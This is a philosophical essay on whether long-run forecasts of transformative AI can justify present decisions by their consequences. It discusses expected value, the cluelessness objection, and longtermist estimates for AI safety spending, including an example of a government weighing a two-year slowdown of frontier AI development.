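# Whether long-run forecasts of transformative AI can justify decisions by their consequences

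## What it means to justify a decision by its consequences, and what AI forecasts predict

Long-run forecasts of artificial intelligence are estimates, often reaching decades ahead, of what AI systems will be able to do and how they will change society. Many concern transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People cite these forecasts to justify decisions they have to make now by arguing from consequences, that is, that a decision is right because the future will go better with it than without it. This argument seems to require some ability to foresee the future, but philosophers and forecasters disagree about how much it requires and whether AI forecasts provide it.

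*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, names government officials who set national policy, investors who allocate capital and laboratory leaders who plan research as users of such forecasts. Language models drafted most of the text and the authors checked it. The arrival date of advanced AI matters more for some of these people's decisions than for others. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues say safety and security measures should follow what AI systems can do, since a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have it. They say labour and education policy can wait for visible effects on jobs. Assumptions about the date can also change the advice a lot. In war games in 2024, players recommended very different policies depending on how they defined human-level AI and how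 much warning they thought they had.

### Consequences and rightness

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. The best-known version is the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, classic utilitarians hold that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, counting everyone, than any other act open to the agent. They took the good to be pleasure. Other consequentialists replace pleasure with satisfied preferences, or add knowledge, freedom or fairness to the list of goods.

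The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an act's consequences are the things that happen if you do it rather than its alternatives, so identifying them requires a comparison. If every AI company were about to stop training new models anyway, their stopping would not be a consequence of a government's order to stop. People who are not consequentialists can also argue from consequences. An official may think that promises and rights matter in themselves and still defend a particular policy entirely by its effects. She then faces the same questions about foresight as a consequentialist does.

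Consequentialists disagree about whether to judge an act by its actual consequences or by those the agent had reason to expect. In an example from the Stanford entry, Alice buys a bus ticket for a runaway teenager who wants to go home, and the teenager dies when the bus has a freak accident. Judged by the actual consequences, Alice acted wrongly, though some utilitarians add that nobody should blame her. She did nothing wrong if foreseeable or likely consequences are what count. Hooker calls the two positions actual-consequence consequentialism and expected-value consequentialism in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*.

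A standard of rightness is also distinct from a method of deciding. Critics have long complained that utilitarianism requires people to calculate every effect of every act on every person for all time. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that objections based on the difficulty of applying the theory confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for choosing among them. The Stanford entry draws a comparison with golf, where the laws of physics govern the flight of the ball but the golfer does not calculate forces before the shot. Similarly, an investor may judge investments by their total return and do best by buying an index fund without trying to predict returns. Hooker argues that consequentialists should prescribe a way of deciding that relies mostly on rules.

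An act can meet a standard of rightness without anyone knowing that it does. But a government that offers its citizens a justification for an act claims to have reasons now for thinking that the act meets the standard. Those reasons can come from a forecast, a calculation or a rule that has worked well before.

### Credence and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who firmly believes that they are alive but is less confident that next month's talk will go well. A forecaster who gives transformative AI a 30 percent chance of arriving by some date is reporting a credence.

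Expected value combines credences with a judgement of how good each outcome would be. For an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

$$EV(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,V(o)$$

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella has value 5, getting wet has value 0, and being dry with free hands has value 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 4.4, so the walker should leave it, even though the probabilities and the order of the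 values are the same. An official and a venture capitalist who accept the same AI forecast can likewise reach opposite decisions because they weigh security against innovation differently.

For a choice between two acts, only the difference between their expected values matters:

$$EV(a) - EV(b) = \sum_{o} \big[P(o \mid a) - P(o \mid b)\big]\,V(o)$$

If an outcome is equally likely under both acts, the bracket is zero and the outcome drops out, however good or bad it would be. Adding the same amount to the value of every outcome doesn't change the comparison either, because it raises both totals equally. So the possibility of an enormously valuable future, or the likelihood of a disaster, gives no reason to prefer one act until someone shows that the outcome is more likely under one act than the other.

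The expression P(o | a) can be read in two ways. Evidential decision theorists read it as an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of act and outcome together divided by the probability of the act. Causal decision theorists add up the probabilities of the states of the world, outside the agent's control, in which the act would lead to the outcome. The two readings can give different values when the act is a sign of which state holds. For example, if governments tended to restrict AI just after alarming accidents, restrictions and disasters would be correlated even if the restrictions prevented some of the disasters. Justification by consequences fits the causal reading better, since it concerns what the act brings about.

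The formula does not guarantee that the credences are good. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often events occur. For example, about 70 percent of the events to which she gives a 70 percent probability should occur. Checking this requires a set of forecasts with known outcomes, which, as Sarma and colleagues point out, does not yet exist for human-level AI.

### How much an agent would have to foresee

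The predictability condition requires that an agent be able to foresee consequences well enough to rank the available acts by them. "Well enough" can mean at least three things, and much depends on which one a critic or defender means.

On the most demanding reading, to justify a decision by its consequences, the agent must foresee all of them. Nobody can do this, even for a decision as small as buying a bus ticket, and most consequentialists deny that their theory requires it.

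A more moderate reading requires a warranted ranking of the acts by expected value. The agent needs credences about what would follow from each act, and her evidence must support them, but she need not know what will happen. A government that chose a credence of 0.6 without evidence could calculate expected values but would have no justification. Alice meets this standard even though her act ended in a death. An agent who fully meets it also knows roughly how much the acts differ in expected value.

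On the least demanding reading, the agent needs to know only which act is better, not by how much. In the umbrella example, let *p* be the chance of rain. With the original values, taking the umbrella beats leaving it by 5 − 10(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 5, which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. So the walker can decide without the figure 0.6, as long as she knows that rain is more likely than not. If carrying the umbrella were no burden, she would not need to know even that, because taking it would be better in rain and at least as good in any other weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who tortured and killed his children. This might conceivably prevent some greater harm that they would have done as adults, but that is very unlikely, and observers can judge the act wrong without tracing its effects any further.

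If only consequences count, knowing which of two acts has better consequences is enough to choose between them. Someone who must also weigh those consequences against a broken promise or a violated right needs some idea of how much better they are. Some philosophers deny that we know even which act has better consequences once we count distant effects, an objection known as cluelessness.

### What forecasts of AI predict

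Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, originally defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often use measurable versions of this definition, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by ability, as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. A company could have AGI in its laboratory that is not transformative because law, cost or strategy limits its effects outside.

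Some forecasts predict when a capability will arrive, and others predict what it will do to society. Sarma and colleagues treat wide deployment as a separate stage between the two, and the gaps between stages can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. AI may spread faster because it runs on computers that people already have. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median dates for high-level machine intelligence and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart.

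Effects on society are harder to forecast than capabilities because they depend on the setting as well as the technology. An essay on anticipatory ethics from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of the early prediction that the internet would inevitably shut people up in echo chambers, which turned out to be much too simple. The essay proposes that ethicists stay within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that we can understand reasonably well from what we know of present AI and institutions. Within that range, they would ask which features of a system make particular harms or benefits more likely, rather than make overall predictions. The essay leaves open whether transformative AI lies inside the horizon. It may not, because transformative AI is defined as bringing change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which would remake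 the institutions that the method holds more or less fixed.

A decision-maker also needs to know how a decision would change a capability's arrival or effects. This requires conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a stated event or decision occurs. According to Sarma and colleagues, decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because the forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. An official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance still knows little about whether her policy would raise or lower that chance. In terms of the formula, she has P(o) but needs P(o | a) − P(o | b).

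### A government considering a two-year slowdown

Take a government that is deciding whether to slow frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose systems, for two years. It might do so by limiting the computing power that developers may use to train a new model. The alternative is to let development run on. To justify the slowdown by its consequences, the government would have to foresee, to whatever degree the predictability condition demands:

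- how fast AI would advance, during the two years and afterwards, if it did nothing;
- whether the limit would slow development or mostly move it abroad;
- how rival states would respond, and who would be ahead at the end;
- what researchers and legislators would do with the extra time;
- which benefits would come late, and who would suffer from the delay;
- whether progress would then resume at its old pace or jump to catch up;
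- whether any of this would still matter a century later.

Some of these support opposite conclusions about a slowdown. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes how regulation falls behind technology, partly because developers know more than regulators and can pay far higher salaries. A two-year slowdown might let regulators catch up. But it would also delay the possible benefits of faster science that the survey describes, including treatments for disease and breakthroughs that come early enough to avert a pandemic. Faster science could also make dangerous pathogens easier to build.

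For the last item on the list, Clarke and Whittlestone distinguish several ways in which AI could affect the far future, which they take to begin about 100 years after the decision. It could change the probability of a global catastrophe or human extinction. It could change the probability of lock-in, a state of the world that would last a very long time once reached, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody can dislodge. Or it could change how good the world is at every later time, for example by eliminating all disease. The government would need to judge how a two-year delay would affect each of these.

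A stripped-down version shows what the forecasts have to deliver. Suppose that only two things are at stake: a catastrophe that would do harm *L*, and a fixed cost *C* in benefits lost to the delay. Let the probability of the catastrophe be *p* without the slowdown and *p* − *d* with it. Then

$$EV(\text{slow}) - EV(\text{continue}) = dL - C$$

and *p* has disappeared. If the slowdown cuts the probability by one percentage point, it is worth having when the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as the delay, and this is so whether the cut is from 10 percent to 9 or from 40 to 39. A forecast of *p* still helps, because *d* cannot be larger than *p*: if the catastrophe is very unlikely to begin with, no slowdown can gain much by preventing it. But *d* can also be negative. If the limit drove development to a less careful country, the government would be paying *C* to make the catastrophe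 more likely.

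## Whether justification by consequences requires foreseeing them

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore stated actual-consequence consequentialism in a strict form. He wrote that an act can be our duty only if the whole world will be better for it than for any alternative. Nobody can check this, so on Moore's view a person may do the right thing without anyone ever being able to tell. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, defends the idea with a thought experiment about a magic lever. You have to pull it left or right, and you know only that the fate of the world depends on its position. Chappell argues that it would be strange to conclude that the fate of the world doesn't matter morally because you have no way of finding out how to save it.

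In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) compares ignorance of consequences with scepticism about the external world. Most people who can't refute the sceptic go on believing in a world independent of their minds. Dorsey argues that ignorance of consequences should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles these people.

Neither reply helps someone who has to choose. Cowen (2006), in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, sets out the usual complaint that all the evidence may favour an act that then has horrible results, and that nobody can ever be sure an act was right, because its effects continue through history.

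### Lenman's objection

James Lenman made the complaint more precise in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He starts from the fact that some causal systems are extremely sensitive to small changes. In an example Chappell adapts from Lenman, a doctor many centuries ago saves the life of a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. The doctor's act looked clearly good but had disastrous consequences.

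The same thing happens with much smaller acts. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, follows the effects of stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both people reach every later point on their journeys at a slightly different time, so they hold up some passers-by for a few seconds and let others get ahead, which changes who meets whom. Some of those affected are going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything this child does that the other would not have done is an effect of the stop, and so are the lives of the child's descendants. The number of people who owe their existence to the stop grows with each generation.

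Lenman calls the effects that an agent can foresee visible and the rest invisible. Put in steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. Nearly every act changes who will exist, and the effects of that run on indefinitely.
2. The visible effects are therefore a tiny part of the total, and the invisible ones include enormous goods and harms.
3. Nobody has any idea whether the invisible effects of one act are better than those of another.
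4. So if only consequences count, nobody has any idea what they ought to do.
5. An adequate moral theory must be able to guide action, so consequentialism is not adequate.

Chappell and Dorsey can accept everything up to the last step and deny that a true theory must guide us. Most other replies try to show that we do have some idea of what to do.

The argument also applies to people who are not consequentialists. Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to good consequences, and an agent who can't tell which act has good consequences can't give them any weight. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, mentions a related argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill against theories that forbid causing serious harm. Almost anything we do will eventually cause serious harm to someone, so a person who strictly obeyed such a rule could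 do nothing.

Lenman's solution is for agents to concern themselves only with visible consequences. He grants that invisible ones matter, but in the way that earthquakes matter, and he thinks we can't sensibly bring up Hitler's crimes when we assess the doctor who saved Hitler's ancestor. Chappell finds this a strange use of "moral", since a decent person cares about earthquakes and future dictators and wants fewer of both. Part of the disagreement is only about blame. Everyone agrees that the doctor is no worse a person because of Hitler, but that doesn't settle whether doctors should consider distant effects when they decide what to do.

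### Whether effects fade or cancel out

Moore had already seen the difficulty and suggested that later events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever act we choose, so that after a while an act leaves only trifling changes spread over a wide area. He presented this as a claim consequentialists would have to defend, but the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart asserted it without defending it in 1973. Smart wrote that remote effects approach zero like the furthest ripples on a pond, and he thought we couldn't know what to do unless we could leave them out.

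Greaves answers both of them with the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her can change who is later born. The difference between what one person does in a lifetime and what another would have done is usually far from trivial, and often matters more, for better or worse, than one safe crossing. The number of people who exist because of the act increases over time, so its effects grow. Norcross (1990), in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, also sees no good reason to believe that an act's effects fade with time, though he thinks consequentialists don't need that assumption.

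Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to show that the good and bad effects of an act probably won't come close to cancelling out over the centuries. Suppose that each of *n* later effects makes the world better or worse by the same amount *v*, with equal probability and independently of the others. Some effects will almost certainly cancel, but the expected distance of the sum from zero is about 0.8*v*√*n* for large *n*. After 10,000 effects the total is typically about 80*v* above or below zero, and after a million about 800*v*, while the visible benefit of helping the old lady stays the same size.

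Greaves accepts that, for any two acts, we can never be justified in being much more than 50 percent confident that either one will actually have better consequences than the other.

### The symmetry reply

Expected-value consequentialists can accept this too, because they rank acts using the agent's credences. Suppose that, as a remote effect of what you do today, a murderous dictator might come to power in the 22nd century if you do *a* but not if you do *b*, or the other way round. If you have the same credence in both possibilities, he is equally likely under either act and doesn't affect how they rank. If this holds for every unforeseeable effect, the foreseeable ones alone settle which act has the higher expected value. This requires the agent's expectations about the unforeseeable effects to cancel, but not the effects themselves. Greaves uses the term "simple cluelessness" for this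 sort of ignorance, where we have no reason to think that distant effects favour one act over another.

Her argument depends on what counts as foreseeable, which for her includes any effect that we have clear reason to think more likely after one act than another, even if it is very unlikely either way. So if an act raises the chance of disaster from one in a million to two in a million, the calculation still includes that risk.

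Lenman objected that the reply needs a principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in rival claims when the evidence gives no more reason to believe one than another. Applied without limits, the principle leads to contradictions, although it seems obvious for a coin you know nothing about. In Greaves's example, you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that each book has a cover of a single colour. Your credence that the cover is red should apparently be one half, because you have no evidence about whether it is red, but also one tenth, because you have no evidence about which of ten colours it is. Quantities on a continuous scale cause more trouble because there is often no natural way to divide them. If you know only that a square has sides between 0 and 2 metres long, indifference about the length gives a probability of one half that they are shorter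 than 1 metre. Indifference about the area, which is between 0 and 4 square metres, gives a probability of one quarter that the sides are shorter than 1 metre.

Greaves thinks many philosophers go too far when they conclude from such cases that no principle of this kind is true. Statisticians who interpret medical trials usually start from a "flat" prior, which spreads credence evenly before the data come in, and a patient who rejected all indifference reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about the results. Something like the principle must therefore hold in some cases, even though nobody yet knows how to state its limits. She thinks the case of the old lady is clearly one where it holds. For every story in which helping her leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. Without the principle, we couldn't criticise someone who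 was 90 percent sure, for no reason, that helping would produce him.

This seems right about stories that differ only in which act comes first, but it is more doubtful that ordinary choices contain only such stories. Friederich notes that someone who helps the old lady is more likely to be her friend in five years, or to have fallen in love with her son, so the probabilities of remote effects are not exactly equal. He suggests a looser test, on which cluelessness is simple when we have no reason to expect the unforeseeable consequences of either act to be substantially better. He relates this test to how easily small changes in circumstances would break the causal link. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails altogether. For example, old people might tell their grandchildren about kind strangers, and the children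 might grow up more generous as a result. Then even a small act of help would push the future in a particular direction, and we would have to ask whether that direction is good. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, is sceptical of indifference reasoning even in the simple cases.

Chappell tries to do without the principle, arguing that saving a child has an expected value of one life saved and that anyone who wants to change that estimate must show that another is better supported, not just point out how much we don't know. That is a fair demand, but leaving the estimate unchanged has the same practical result as giving the invisible effects an expected value of zero, and Lenman would ask what entitles us to the zero. He thought it sophistry to treat a zero that comes from knowing an act will have no large effects like one that comes from total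 ignorance about effects we know to be huge. Chappell agrees that the situations differ but thinks the difference should show in how we feel and in how much we want to know more. It can also affect what we do, because someone who knows that an act has no remote effects would waste money by investigating them, while someone who is merely ignorant might learn something that changes her mind.

### Smith, Jones and Wilson

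Norcross avoids part of this difficulty by choosing a case in which the probabilities are given. You are on a humanitarian mission to a dictatorship, and the dictator, whom you have reason to trust, lets you decide whether a prisoner called Smith lives or dies. If you refuse to choose, Smith dies. Meanwhile, someone is tossing a coin, whose result you will never learn, to link your decision to a second prisoner, Jones. Jones shares Smith's fate if the coin lands heads and gets the opposite if it lands tails.

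Choosing life for Smith saves him for certain and gives Jones an even chance, so it saves an expected 1.5 lives, compared with 0.5 for choosing death. Life is obviously the right choice, and you can't regret it, because the outcome is at least as good however the coin lands.

Norcross then adds a third prisoner, Wilson, with a coin of his own. Choosing life for Smith now saves two lives in expectation, and choosing death saves one. But there is a one in four chance that both coins land tails, in which case saving Smith kills the other two. The invisible stakes are now larger than the visible ones, but the choice is still clear. Norcross thinks it stays clear even if seven million other prisoners depend on your decision. You can accept that saving Smith might have bad effects that massively outweigh the good one, and still decide by the good one alone.

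If a separate fair coin links each of the seven million to Smith, the number of other people who live will typically differ by about 2,100 between your two options, and you don't know which option saves more of them. The chance that saving Smith produces the better outcome is about 50.015 percent. Yet the expected difference is still exactly one life, as it was with only two prisoners.

Lenman described a reason to save one life against such a background as a drop in the ocean. Chappell replies that the strength of a reason depends on the size of the drop. Norcross makes the same point in response to Bernard Williams, who imagined an agent for whom some situations are so monstrous that it can no longer matter what happens. Norcross answers that if seven million murders were morally no different from seven million and one, an Allied soldier arriving at Auschwitz would have no moral reason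 to prevent one last killing.

I think the coins are the weak point of the example. Norcross admits that we don't face the future with probabilities of exactly 1 and exactly 1/2, but he says that a more complicated example would make the same point. Whether it would depends on the complications. Suppose the coins land tails 50.00001 percent of the time. Saving Smith then costs an expected 1.4 other lives, so you should let him die. With so many lives at stake, a bias far too small for anyone to notice reverses the decision. You can ignore the other prisoners only if you have no more reason to suspect a bias in one direction than in the other. So the argument works for simple cluelessness but not for complex cluelessness, where there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

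In reply to the objection, Cowen argues that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue even when our estimates of the long run vary enormously. Uncertainty about the long run might outweigh the benefit of a slightly shorter wait at a kerb, but it would not outweigh the benefit of preventing a massacre. Greaves reads him as relying on the idea that unforeseen effects cancel out, at least for "big" acts, and she rejects that idea for both big and small acts.

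In the prisoner example, if your choice visibly saved 5,000 people instead of Smith alone, and seven million others still depended on fair coins, the chance that it led to the better outcome would be about 97 percent. With seven billion others, it would be about 52 percent. A large visible benefit therefore gives some assurance about the actual result, but less as the invisible stakes grow, and Lenman thinks they keep growing for as long as there are people. The coins don't change the expected benefit, which is 5,000 lives in both cases and would be one life if the choice saved only Smith.

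### A doctor with three drugs

Many consequentialists had reasons for preferring expected value that were unrelated to the distant future. Frank Jackson's 1991 paper *Decision-theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* describes a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without quite curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which.

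She should clearly prescribe A, even though she knows that one of B and C would have better consequences. If a complete cure has a value of 100, partial relief 90 and death −10,000, then A has an expected value of 90, and B and C each have (100 − 10,000)/2 = −4,950. A doctor who wanted the best chance of choosing the best drug would prescribe B or C, because each has a 50 percent chance of being the best drug and A has none.

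An actual-consequence consequentialist can use Bales's distinction to answer that prescribing A is a sensible way to decide but not the right act. On this view, a conscientious doctor will sometimes knowingly do wrong. Jackson thought this mistakes what ethics is about. Mason (2015) quotes him in *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility* as saying that a guide to action must "in some appropriate sense be present to the agent's mind".

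As with the umbrella, Jill can't settle the choice just by knowing how the outcomes rank and how likely each one is. If the wrong drug only caused a rash, with a value of 85, B and C would each have an expected value of 92.5, and she should take the gamble. So she also needs some idea of how bad the worst outcome is.

Howard-Snyder, in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (1997), went further and argued that actual-consequence (or objective) consequentialism requires the impossible. She relied on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which Andrić (2016) explains as the claim that you have a moral obligation to do something only if you can do it. In Mason's example, if you see through a telescope that someone is drowning miles away, you have no duty to teleport to the pond. Howard-Snyder's example is chess. You can't beat Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion, because you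 don't know which moves would beat him, even though you are physically able to make every one of them. In the same way, she argued, we can perform the act that has the best consequences, but we can't produce the best consequences.

Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, doubted that we typically can't produce the best consequences. He added that even if there is a sense in which we can't, objective consequentialism does not require us to produce them in that sense. For instance, it might require someone only to pull the left lever, which she can do. Qizilbash (1999), in a comment on Howard-Snyder's article that shares its title, *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, thought that she had not taken seriously enough a version of the theory restricted to acts we can perform. But he also thought that related arguments count against this version and cause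 problems for versions based on the agent's own beliefs. Howard-Snyder defended her argument in *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999).

The chess analogy is most convincing when success takes a long series of lucky choices. A beginner has almost no chance of finding forty good moves in a row against Karpov. Someone in front of one lever has an even chance of moving it the right way, and if she does, it sounds odd to insist afterwards that she couldn't have saved the world, though she couldn't have done it on purpose. Mason's own principle may better explain the argument's appeal. She holds that a moral theory must define right action so that an agent could reasonably be responsible for acting rightly or wrongly, and it is hard to hold anyone responsible for moving a lever the wrong way by bad luck. She notes that consequentialists widely accept a weak form of the principle but disagree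 about how much more it demands.

### Whether the consequences of the other act exist

Hájek thinks that consequentialists who judge acts by their actual consequences have a worse problem than not knowing what those consequences are. They compare an act's consequences with those of its alternatives, but an act that nobody performs has no consequences. If you help an old lady instead of going to the pub, there is no trip to the pub whose results you could compare. So these consequentialists must mean the consequences that going to the pub would have had, and Hájek doubts that there are any facts about those over the long run.

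Suppose you had gone to the pub and someone had later tossed a coin. If the world is not deterministic, it is true neither that the coin would have landed heads nor that it would have landed tails. The same goes for which ticket would have won the next lottery, which child would have been conceived next, and what would have happened to everyone that child met. Hájek thinks statements like "the coin would have landed heads" are false, while the philosopher Robert Stalnaker thinks they are neither true nor false. Either way, there is no single future that the trip would have produced.

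Determinism doesn't solve the problem, because "going to the pub" covers a vast number of slightly different events. Arriving 17 milliseconds after a certain second might have led eventually to a world of saints, and arriving at 18 milliseconds to a world of tyrants. No fact determines which you would have done. We could describe the act down to the millisecond, but you can't choose to act that precisely. Hájek calls this inability clumsiness, and it would remain even if God told you which arrival time was best. Even the exact description would cover only you, while the future also depends on the state of everything else.

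Several philosophers accept that for every unperformed act there is a fact about exactly how history would have gone. Hájek takes their view seriously but objects that these would have to be infinitely many basic facts that nothing in the actual world makes true. A consequentialist might avoid the question by counting only short-term effects described in general terms, such as that the old lady would be happier for a few minutes, but a theory that counts only what would happen can't explain why some risky acts are so wrong. For example, a psychopath could set a device to destroy the world at once if a fair coin lands heads. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he did this, because the coin might land tails.

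Hájek's remedy is to restate consequentialism in terms of probabilities. An act that nobody performs has no consequences, but there are still chances conditional on it. The chance of heads given that you go to the pub is one half even if you stay away. Chances are also much less sensitive to detail than outcomes are, so a millisecond's difference in timing makes practically no difference to them. He compares an act to the release of balls into a Galton board, an upright board with rows of pegs that knock each ball left or right on its way down. Nobody can predict where one ball will land, but many balls form a bell-shaped heap under the point of release, and moving that point to the left moves the heap left. He thinks that the possible consequences of serial killing are likewise centred on a lower value than those of donating to Oxfam, and that we can be almost certain of this without knowing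 how either would turn out. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, similarly argues from statistical theory that we have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and so to adopt strategies based on them.

The Galton board comparison is persuasive because the board's pegs are evenly spaced and don't systematically push balls to one side. Applying it to history requires assuming that later events don't systematically reverse an act's effect. That assumption is easy to believe about murder but less obvious when the visible difference between two acts is small, and Hájek admits that in many harder cases our credences may yield no definite verdict.

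### How much each version asks an agent to foresee

On the actual-consequence view, an act can be right even if no one foresees its consequences, but an agent who wants to justify it needs reasons to think that its total consequences are better than those of the alternatives. In principle, she needs to know only which act is better, which is the least demanding reading of the predictability condition. In practice, which act is better depends on remote effects, and she could find out only by foreseeing almost all of them, so she must come close to satisfying the most demanding reading. If Hájek is right, even perfect knowledge would not be enough, because there would be no complete set of alternative consequences for her to know.

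Consequentialists who define expected value by the credences the evidence supports ask for the moderate standard, a warranted ranking of the acts by expected value. An agent can often rank two acts this way without putting a number on either. The philosopher Fred Feldman argued that an agent is even more clueless about expected value than about actual consequences, because she would have to work out the expected value of each act. Greaves replies that she needs only the difference between them. In Norcross's palace, you have no idea how many prisoners will live, but you know that choosing life for Smith raises the expected number of survivors by one. The same holds for Hájek's version, which uses chances instead of credences. The agent needs only evidence that one act has better prospects than the other.

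Some consequentialists hold that an agent's own credences determine what is right for her, whether or not she has evidence for them. This view requires almost no foresight. But Hájek points out that if any consistent set of credences is allowed, the theory is too permissive to be a basis for morality, and an agent who relied on it could not justify her act to anyone who didn't share her credences.

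Lenman asks agents to foresee only the visible consequences of their acts, but these can include effects in the distant future. If a company buries waste in drums that will leak in 500 years, the leak is a visible consequence, because there is good evidence that it will happen if the company buries the waste and won't if it doesn't. An agent may disregard an effect, even one that happens tomorrow, when she has no more reason to connect it with one act than with the other.

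## The case for acting on expected value over the long run

Longtermists believe that some present decisions change how likely certain events are in the very distant future. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the bolder view that the effects of our present actions on the far future matter most. They claim that in the biggest decisions people face, such as how a society should spend its money, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the next hundred years or so.

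They mean expected benefits, given what the agent knows when she decides, so they can agree with Lenman that the actual remote effects of almost everything we do are unpredictable. Their calculations add up welfare across everyone who will ever live, as a total utilitarian would, though they argue that the conclusion still holds under several variations of this assumption.

The argument starts from how many people may live after us. If humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with 10 billion lives in each century, then 10¹⁴ people (a hundred trillion) are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill call this their restricted estimate. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, because they give some credence to space settlement and conscious digital minds. They also use a "low" estimate of 10¹⁸. The possible futures differ so much in size that the largest one with any credence tends to dominate the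 average. For example, a 0.01 percent credence that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives by itself.

The size of the future is a reason to do something only if doing it would change that future. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for something a society could buy that would do more expected good in the far future than the best available purchase does in the near future. Their near-future benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

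### An estimate for AI safety

Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence about how much AI safety work achieves. Expert judgement, they report, tends to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from artificial superintelligence at between 1 and 10 percent. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly outperforms humans at virtually every intellectual task. They assume a chance of only 0.1 percent over the coming century, which they consider highly conservative, and they estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The spending then lowers the probability of catastrophe by

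$$0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. Multiplying by the number of future people gives a benefit equivalent to saving 100 lives on the restricted estimate and a trillion on the main one.

They make similar estimates for finding the remaining large asteroids and for strengthening health systems against pandemics. The table shows the expected lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100.

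| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness do worse than bednets, and only AI safety does better. So for someone who gives no credence to space settlement or digital minds, the case depends on AI safety, the option with the weakest evidence behind its numbers. But AI safety spending could be 4,000 times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill suppose and still match bednets on this estimate.

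The margin allows for error in the size of the effect but not in its direction. Friederich argues that the results of serious attempts to shape the long-term future are inherently hard to predict, which makes such attempts prone to backfire. If safety research made AI systems more commercially attractive and sped up a race to build them, the same enormous numbers would be a reason not to do it.

The estimate is also for the first dollars spent. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill described AI safety as extremely neglected and said the only major foundation with a key focus on it spent less than $30 million a year. They are not sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world were already spending 10 percent of its income on the best long-term projects. In a later chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney say the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of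 the view, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is more plausible.

### States that tend to last

Even if the future is huge, the expected difference between two acts might shrink with time until our evidence gives us no reason to expect better results from one than from the other. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and accept that it is true of some decisions. It resembles Smart's claim about ripples on a pond, but it is much more plausible because it concerns expected effects instead of actual ones.

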